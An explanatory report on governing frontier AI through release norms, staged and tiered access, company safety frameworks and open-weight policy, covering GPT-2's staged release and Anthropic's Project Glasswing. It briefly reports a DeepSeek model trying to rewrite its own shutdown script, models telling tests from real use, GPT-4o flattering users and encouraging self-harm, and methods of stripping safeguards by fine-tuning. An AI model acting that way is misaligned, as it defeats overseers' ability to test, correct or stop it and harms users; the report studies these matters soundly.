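# Managing AI risk without tight regulation: release norms, staged access, customer checks and company safety frameworks

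## What are the alternatives to tight regulation?

Governments and companies can limit the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in several ways without a licensing system or a detailed safety code in law. Researchers can agree to hold back certain methods. A developer can release a new model to a few users first, check who those users are, or publish rules for its own conduct. A firm that rents out computing power can ask its customers what they want it for. Governments can broker pledges, or request early access to new models without requiring it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, found that the industry still manages risk mostly through measures like these. However, a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into legal duties.

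### Models, weights and compute

The tools mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A general-purpose model can write prose, write code and answer chemistry questions, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as ranking search results.

AI models learn their abilities from data instead of having them programmed by hand. A developer feeds a very large amount of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units when the network makes mistakes. The numbers that record those strengths are called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

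Training takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. Developers measure training compute in operations (FLOP), the calculations the chips perform. The first stage of training alone can occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Some developers own their chips and others rent them, but a newcomer who wants to build a frontier model must first get access to a lot of them, which is why people often propose putting checks on compute.

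Many developers keep a model's weights to themselves and let customers send requests through a chat application or an API, a connection to a model running on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. The developer can then monitor requests, refuse some of them, close an account, or change the safeguards for everybody at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. This greatly benefits small firms and academic researchers, who can study the model, adapt it to a minority language, and keep sensitive data on their own machines. But users can also remove the safeguards, the developer cannot see what they do, and nobody can recall the copies. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests, so an ability that one company offers only through an API may be available for download fairly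 soon afterwards.

### Misuse and loss of control

The most serious forms of misuse are cyberattacks and making weapons. AI systems can find flaws in software and write malicious code. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is thinner. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon, but this does not show that the models would help.

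Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, can happen without an ill-intentioned user. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, but that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which could cause testers to miss a dangerous ability. By September, AI companies had disclosed hacking incidents involving their own models. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, warned that the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improve, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

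Criminal misuse and misbehavior by the model itself require different tools. Customer checks may keep a criminal from getting access to a model, but they don't address a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

### From informal norm to licence

Regulatory models range from command-and-control, through co-regulation, to several forms of self-regulation, according to *The spectrum of regulatory models and its application to the digital economy*, an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development working paper by King, Cohen and colleagues. The tools for frontier AI fit on a similar spectrum.

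Informal norms are the loosest alternative. For example, developers commonly publish a "model card" or "system card" with a new model, describing how they tested it and where it falls short. Where no law requires a card, a developer that doesn't publish one risks little beyond its standing with its peers.

A published promise is firmer because outsiders can quote it back to the company. The most detailed kind is the safety framework, which sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the company promises to add safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices build a biological weapon, the company tightens security and monitoring. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Each company writes its own rules, usually judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the rules later.

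A developer can forbid harmful applications in its terms of use, and a customer who breaks this contract may lose their account or face a lawsuit. But the contract mostly imposes duties on the customer, so it does little to restrain the developer.

Governments can ask companies to sign pledges, which the companies can break without a legal penalty. The White House collected a set in 2023, 16 developers signed another at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and in September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several leading companies signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". A government can also make a standing offer that companies are free to decline. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order issued in June, directed officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to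 certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order covers models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the National Security Agency determines. It also bars reading those provisions as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Disclosure laws are legally binding but leave most safety decisions to the company. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring the makers of the most capable models to test them and reduce the risks they find.

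Licensing is at the tight end of the range of regulation. It requires a company to get permission before it acts, whereas ordinary enforcement punishes the company after it has broken a rule. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) describe a licence to release a frontier model widely and, possibly, another to develop one. They compare this with licensing in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and think it warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. A fuller version is called approval regulation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the term for a system in which government clears a product for development, production and marketing, as American regulators do for aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants.

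Regulation is tight when a company may no longer decide for itself whether its precautions are good enough, either because it needs a permit or because the law prescribes the precautions in detail. Laws vary in how detailed they are. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that names the exact test protocol a developer must follow. A statute made only of principles binds everyone but can still leave companies plenty of room to choose their precautions. The AI Act is a borderline case, with general duties in the statute and a voluntary code of practice that spells out how to meet them.

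Many tools can be either voluntary or required. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice borrowed from banking, a firm verifies a customer's identity and intentions before serving them. An AI developer or cloud provider can choose to run these checks, or a government can require them, as some of the proposals that Schuett and colleagues cite would do for compute providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one scenario in which industry adopts controls on chips and data centres under pressure from customers and investors, and another in which a government imposes them. The United States imposed one such control in a 2023 executive order, since withdrawn, that required developers and cloud providers to report large training runs. Even the 2026 accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law.

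### Why governments and companies choose looser tools

One reason to consider alternatives is that the best models improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Rules can become outdated in the meantime. For example, several governments used training compute to decide which models need extra care, and developers then found ways to make models more capable by using more compute when the models run. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

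Another argument for the alternatives is that developers know more about their models than regulators do. They know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how a model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Even people who want binding law accept the difficulty. Schuett and colleagues favour mandatory principles under close supervision, but they warn that specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, and that regulators have limited expertise. Anderljung and colleagues also acknowledge that premature rules could become fixed before anyone understands the technology well.

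Then there is competition between countries. Governments increasingly treat AI as a strategic asset, and they hesitate to slow their own developers if they expect rivals to press on. In the June 2026 order the White House credited America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Companies have their own motives. A voluntary measure lets them try different ways of meeting a goal and use one approach across countries with different legal systems, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

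### Four points at which to intervene

Training is the earliest chance to act. A compute provider can question a customer who orders an unusually large amount of computing power, and a developer can decide not to start a training run or to stop one. Some safety frameworks provide for this. Meta's, in the version that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, called for development to stop at its highest risk level. Governments could also act at this stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) first proposes risk assessments before frontier training runs, and then audits of data centres.

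Internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model before, or without, releasing it, comes next and is easy for outsiders to overlook. According to the primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the companies that build the most advanced systems will use them internally before anyone else gets them. This matters because staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to change code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot has, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). Without the user reports, press coverage and independent research that follow a release, outsiders learn about a model in internal use only if the company chooses to talk about it. Companies also use these systems to build the next ones, so a check made only at release can come late.

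Most of the familiar tools apply to a model's release. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a few users, or releases a weaker version, before giving it to more people. With tiered access, the developer gives verified users capabilities that it blocks for everyone else.

How well misuse can be limited after release depends heavily on who holds the weights. For a model behind an API, the developer can run a misuse classifier, which monitors requests and answers and blocks or flags those that look dangerous. Websites that host open-weight models can take down harmful versions, but they cannot remove copies that people have already made. A rival can also gain some of a closed model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Thieves might also steal the weights, even before release, although Bengio and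 colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

| Point | Tools that act there | Who applies them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Customer checks on buyers of compute; safety frameworks; pauses | Compute providers, developers |
| Internal use | Safety frameworks; security around the weights; limits on what a model may do | Developers |
| Release | Publication norms; staged release; tiered access; early government testing | Researchers, developers, governments by agreement |
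| Spread after release | Misuse classifiers; customer checks on users; hosting rules; limits on distillation | Developers, cloud providers, hosting websites |

A licence could apply at training or at release. Other measures are available at every stage of a model's development and use, but they don't cover each stage equally well. During internal use, they depend almost entirely on the developer, and once the weights are public, the developer can do very little.

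### Four tests

An instrument's legal force is an unreliable guide to its practical effect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts instruments by formal legal status and expressly leaves practical effect aside. That is sensible for a mapping exercise, but it cannot settle whether a norm that everyone follows does more than a statute that nobody enforces. Four tests come closer to answering that question.

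A company can keep a commitment without changing its behaviour, because it can promise to do what it already does. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the signatories of the 2026 accord were already taking some of its steps in some form, or had promised them before. Counting kept promises therefore overstates what the promises achieved. Wang and colleagues want companies to report after making a commitment, partly so that the public can tell whether it changed what they did.

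Voluntary measures cover only the developers that agree to them, and reckless developers have the least reason to agree. Coverage also depends on how the commitments are worded. The first White House pledges of 2023 applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. When eight more companies signed that September, the threshold became models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Some of those signatories promised to protect model weights although they largely did not develop models.

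One test of such a tool is whether companies keep using it when it hurts their business. Publishing a test report costs a company little, but delaying a release for more testing may lose it customers to a less careful rival. Voluntary commitments also give no institution the power to make a company change, delay or withdraw a model, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) documents. Compliance when little is at stake is therefore weak evidence that a company will comply under commercial pressure. Cases in which a company gave up revenue or a lead over its competitors are more informative.

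Outsiders could not easily check whether companies kept their 2023 pledges, which came with no monitoring mechanism. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what companies chose to publish, so they could not distinguish a firm that kept a promise quietly from one that broke it. More disclosure would help, but only up to a point. A company may have good reason to say little about how it protects its model weights, since a full description would be useful to a thief.

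## Can norms about publishing keep dangerous models from spreading?

A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers should put online and what they should hold back. The established norm in AI is to share. Researchers who publish a paper usually upload their code, and often the trained model, so that others can check the result and build on it. The best-documented attempt to establish a competing norm of restraint began in 2019 with a text generator called GPT-2.

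### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. In the announcement, *Better language models*, the company warned that people could use such a system to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model and published a smaller version with 124 million parameters, the weights in the network. In May it adopted staged release and began publishing larger versions one at a time.

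| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Size relative to the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

The gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits of each model size before it published the next, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019). The company also wanted to set a precedent. Jack Clark, its policy director, said the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

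Four research institutions studied the full GPT-2 model before the public could download it. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon bias, and the University of Texas at Austin whether software can detect the text. Some early findings supported OpenAI's concerns. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out some of the better samples. Detection software was right a little over 90% of the time, and OpenAI thought a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. But the company had found no attempts at malicious use by August and little malicious use by November, when it released the full model.

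By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as the GPT-2 version OpenAI was withholding. But OpenAI still knew of no one who had publicly released a full-sized copy. Connor Leahy, a student who reproduced the model, decided not to publish his copy. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also held back a large model, as did the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which had built a news generator called Grover. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own model, noting that it was the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover.

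By the end of August, Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, had recreated an open-source version of GPT-2. Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best available tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI's partners could do that research, but they were a minority of the people working on detection.

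GPT-2's staged release is good evidence that a norm can change what developers do, since several organisations with no obligation to OpenAI copied the approach within months. It is much weaker evidence that a norm can prevent harm, because little misuse followed the full release and there may have been little to prevent. The groups that held models back also gave up very little, because hardly anyone was selling language models in 2019. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good because the work was so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent.

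### How a norm works without a penalty

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on attempts to change how AI researchers share their work, draws on interviews with 42 members of the research community between 2019 and 2021. Shevlane analyses publishing as a "knowledge-control regime", an arrangement that gives people rights and duties over knowledge. Patents and military secrecy are regimes backed by law, while academic publishing relies mostly on custom. Once a paper is out, its authors can insist that others cite it but cannot stop anyone from using the ideas, so an author who fears misuse has to act before publication.

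Norms can still influence researchers, because they care what their peers think of them. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, though, some peers praised its caution while others dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. Imitation was more effective than concern for reputation, since each group that held back a model made it easier for the next to do so. But imitation depends on groups knowing what others plan to do. OpenAI found it difficult to discuss plans with other organisations, because this meant talking candidly about unreleased systems and it often wasn't clear whom to approach.

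Conferences have more leverage because AI researchers build their careers on papers at a few prestigious ones, such as NeurIPS, whose reviewers can reject a paper. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. Shevlane found several problems with this approach: authors had an incentive to avoid controversial topics in their statements, research was often far removed from its eventual applications, and reviewers were used to judging scientific merit. The following year NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist that asks, among many other things, whether authors have discussed possible negative effects on society. This kind of disclosure encourages authors to think about harm but rarely gives them a reason to withhold anything.

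A conference also has no power over a company that skips peer review and announces its model in a blog post, as frontier developers now usually do. Shevlane concluded that reformers had won "some minor successes" but that progress was slow and they met resistance from researchers and the institutions they were trying to change.

OpenAI soon stopped relying on other people's restraint. It offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API and kept the weights private. The model's size also made it expensive to copy, an obstacle that Shevlane calls a "compute moat". This protection lasted only until another developer could afford to train a comparable model and chose to publish it.

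### Why nobody can withdraw open weights

Several developers now routinely release their models' weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show that a developer can't withdraw a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected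 version, but users could keep running the original.

Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill, but only one person has to do it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and upload the result for ordinary users to run. Thousands of such altered text models already exist, according to Casper and colleagues. The largest models need a lot of computing power to run or retrain, which for now limits the most serious misuse of frontier open-weight models mainly to well-resourced groups.

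Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. A capability that is acceptable in a model offered only through an API may be too dangerous in a model that people can download.

### The case for openness

Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model far more thoroughly than one they can only send questions to, and much of what they know about the weakness of safety training comes from this work. For example, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a 2026 statement by the American open-weight developer Thinking Machines, says researchers needed the weights to discover that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can depend on a single pattern in its internal activity. Closed models may well share this weakness, so their developers benefit from the discovery too. Even with the weights, researchers still lack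 some information about a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included full information about the training data.

Openness also spreads power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). If a few companies hold all the capable models, they decide what everyone else may use them for and at what price. Open models give those companies competition. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports in *China Focus* (2026) that Moonshot charges a third of what Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5, with comparable performance in coding. Users can also adapt an open model for purposes that no large company would find profitable. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, under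 a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. Small models like these are far less capable than frontier models, so a norm that covered only the most capable models would not affect them.

The argument from defence is a modern form of Cohen's objection. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to investigate a security breach after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. A defender with its own copy of a model doesn't need a foreign company's permission in an emergency. Z.ai reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But attackers can download the same models, and Axios also reported that open-source AI agents were used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Whether openness helps defenders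 more than attackers depends largely on how quickly organisations fix the flaws the models find. Many are slow, which is a reason to give defenders access to models before everyone else.

Some critics doubt that restricting model releases addresses the right problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through a service that let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). The attack also worked on an open-weight model. This shows that closed models are less secure than their developers would like, but they still differ from open-weight models. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can watch what customers do with it and cut them off, as Thinking Machines acknowledges even while arguing for open weights.

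Many of the people in this debate have money at stake. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, argued in a September 2026 report that GLM-5.3 creates a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to produce more open models, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips used to run them. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". These interests are a reason to give test results more weight than public statements, although they do not make any of the claims wrong.

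### What developers can do before release

As a precaution, developers can filter dangerous knowledge, such as documents about biological weapons, out of a model's training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an experiment in which this filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as standard methods applied after training did. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

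Filtering has limits. It seems to work best when developers can remove a whole technical field. Casper and colleagues note that a version of it was ineffective for gpt-oss. Hacking is particularly hard to filter out, because a model that can find and repair flaws in software has most of the knowledge it needs to exploit them. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. In one test, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper.

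Developers can also try to build safeguards that withstand further training. Designers of these methods often report that they hold up against thousands of training examples. When other researchers attacked the methods, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps, and Casper and colleagues warn that an attacker might need only minutes and a little money to overcome a defence that lasts thousands of steps. The studies of 2025 and 2026 therefore suggest that safeguards added after training can slow a casual user but will not stop a determined one. Filtering the training data holds up better for subjects suited to that approach.

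Since the safeguards may not last, a developer needs to know what its model can do without them. It can find out by retraining a copy to comply with harmful requests and testing it for dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. Thinking Machines has since done the same for its Inkling models. The altered versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than open models that people could already download, and four outside organisations that tested the models reached broadly similar conclusions.

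Thinking Machines was judging marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. This is a reasonable way to judge a single model, since withholding an ability that anyone can download elsewhere achieves little. It is less reassuring over a series of releases, because each developer can publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last. Tse and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up to a large one.

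### Whether open-weight developers share a norm

Practice varied widely in 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 17 July and released the weights ten days later. Krywko gives commercial reasons for the release. Demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's computing capacity, and publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. Thinking Machines held back the smaller of its two Inkling models until it had finished testing. However, Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the larger model's documentation much shorter than usual for an American laboratory.

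Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, whose cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", according to the company's description, *GLM-5.3*. In August it gave selected security partners access in controlled settings and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Anthropic had earlier given a small group of defenders similar access to Claude Mythos Preview. Unlike Anthropic, Z.ai had already decided to publish its model's weights, and it acknowledged that it would then have no control over how people used them.

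DeepSeek went further on paper. On 3 December it published a policy under which a model needs one approval for its online service and another for the release of its weights, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes. The policy sorts models into three tiers in each area of risk:

- L1 models are less capable than the strongest open-weight model available, and DeepSeek can release them after ordinary safety tests.
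- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the frontier. They need further analysis and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
- L3 models match or exceed the frontier. DeepSeek will release their weights only if it can document a sufficient margin of safety, again with the committee's approval.

Before releasing any model for download, DeepSeek tests it without the safeguards of its online service, because the download does not include them, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of trials with the service's filters on and in 40% with them off. DeepSeek commissioned that evaluation, according to Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

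The tiers have the same weakness as other judgements of marginal risk. DeepSeek defines its lowest tier by comparison with the strongest model that anyone has made available. If a rival publishes something more dangerous, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer, so the least cautious developer would set the standard for the others.

Still, some shared habits are emerging. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines all decide whether to release a model's weights separately from whether to launch it as a service, and all accept that some weight releases may need to be delayed. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, would turn such habits into a common procedure. It calls for full release of low-risk models, restricted or staged release of riskier ones, and no release of a model that crosses a red line. It cites GLM-5.3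 as an example of good practice, but the example is less persuasive because Z.ai developed that model. Developers have not agreed on a level of ability beyond which none of them will publish weights, and Thinking Machines says it is still working out what evidence should justify each step towards openness.

The US and Chinese governments have left developers to decide whether to release open weights. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi has called for both openness and control, and that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance them.

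A norm of restraint would be harder to maintain now than in 2019. The groups that copied GPT-2 were mostly researchers with little to lose by waiting, whereas companies such as Moonshot have built their business on open weights. Almost every capable developer would have to comply for the norm to work, because a single release makes a model available to everyone. Liu doubts that companies will reliably follow their own safety rules when those rules conflict with their commercial interests, and DeepSeek's policy is too new to have been tested in this way.

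## How much time does a staged release buy?

OpenAI staged GPT-2's release by publishing larger and larger versions. A developer that keeps its model's weights private and offers access through an API has more options, because it can widen access gradually and narrow it again if something goes wrong.

The simplest form of staged release starts with fewer users. With only a few dozen customers, staff can look closely at how each one uses the model. They can learn whether it is as capable in real work as it was in tests, and whether the customers keep their access secure. A developer can also open the model to everyone but limit what it does, for example by holding back fine-tuning or blocking requests in a dangerous field. Before lifting such a limit, the developer should know how often users get around it and how often it obstructs legitimate work. Another option is to release a weaker model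 first, to test safeguards where a failure would do less damage. In each case, the developer learns little of use if it will widen access on a fixed date regardless of what it finds.

Staging can also give other people time to prepare. This was the main purpose of the best-known staged release of 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an attacker could use) and writing exploits (working attacks that use them). Anthropic withheld it from general release and instead gave it to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. There were twelve launch partners, by the Cloud Security Alliance's count, including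 Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and some 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). It also planned to try new safeguards on a weaker Claude Opus model first, so the plan staged both who could use Mythos and which model got the safeguards first.

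In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

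In the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding power, water and healthcare providers.

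### From discovery to repair

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. No public total exists for the flaws that partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic does publish figures for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. It scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself.

According to early company totals quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects by 22 May and knew of 97 that the maintainers had patched. It had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 75. Anthropic explained that many of the reports were recent, that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down.

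By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The share patched had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports with no known fix had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Recent reports can't account for the whole backlog, because even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those flaws after more than five months.

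These figures make the repair effort look somewhat worse than it was. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some of them describe flaws that don't exist. Anthropic also misses some of the fixes that maintainers make without announcing them.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reached a harsher verdict. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, because Garrity used Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings instead of the dashboard's total. Garrity's earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment before *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026)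 was published.

Garrity's stronger evidence is about the quality of the reports. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious, while the maintainers called 51.3% serious. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 public by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low severity and nine still awaited assessment. False alarms like these take up the time of the people who write the patches.

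Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But a successful programme would produce the same result, since it aims to fix flaws before attackers use them.

The slowest steps are the ones people do. In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This speeds up reporting but shifts more of the work to maintainers.

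### Calculating the time bought

A restricted release gives defenders a head start, which lasts until attackers can get a comparable model from somewhere. This can happen in four ways, so the time bought is the shortest of four periods:

*Time bought = min(leak, rival, open-weight equivalent, own wider release)*

Each period starts on the day the restricted release begins. If defenders need more time than the result, some of the flaws will still be unfixed when attackers arrive.

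For Mythos Preview, the leak came first. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating (Arab News, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). The restriction was still useful, even though it bought no time on a strict reading of the formula, because a few people with unauthorised access can do much less damage than thousands of criminals could, and Anthropic could still cut them off. But they reportedly kept their access for at least two weeks, which suggests that a more dangerous group might have done the same.

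About two weeks after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which anyone could use. AISI tested it and found it comparable to Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's previous model. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to complete the simulated company attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic soon regained a lead when a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's attack simulations. This did not restore the head start, because GPT-5.5 already matched the version that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release. However, an attacker with an ordinary account would have had to get round OpenAI's restrictions on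 harmful requests.

Anthropic made its own wider release on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Claude Fable 5 gave the public Mythos-level ability, with safeguards that block or limit that ability in risky areas. The release ended defenders' head start only to the extent that attackers could defeat the safeguards.

### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight equivalent of the restricted model matters most, because attackers can run it privately and nobody can withdraw it. Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases.

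In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, listed an average lag in general ability of around three months between open and closed models on its page *Open-weight models*. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the lag at four months for models released since January.

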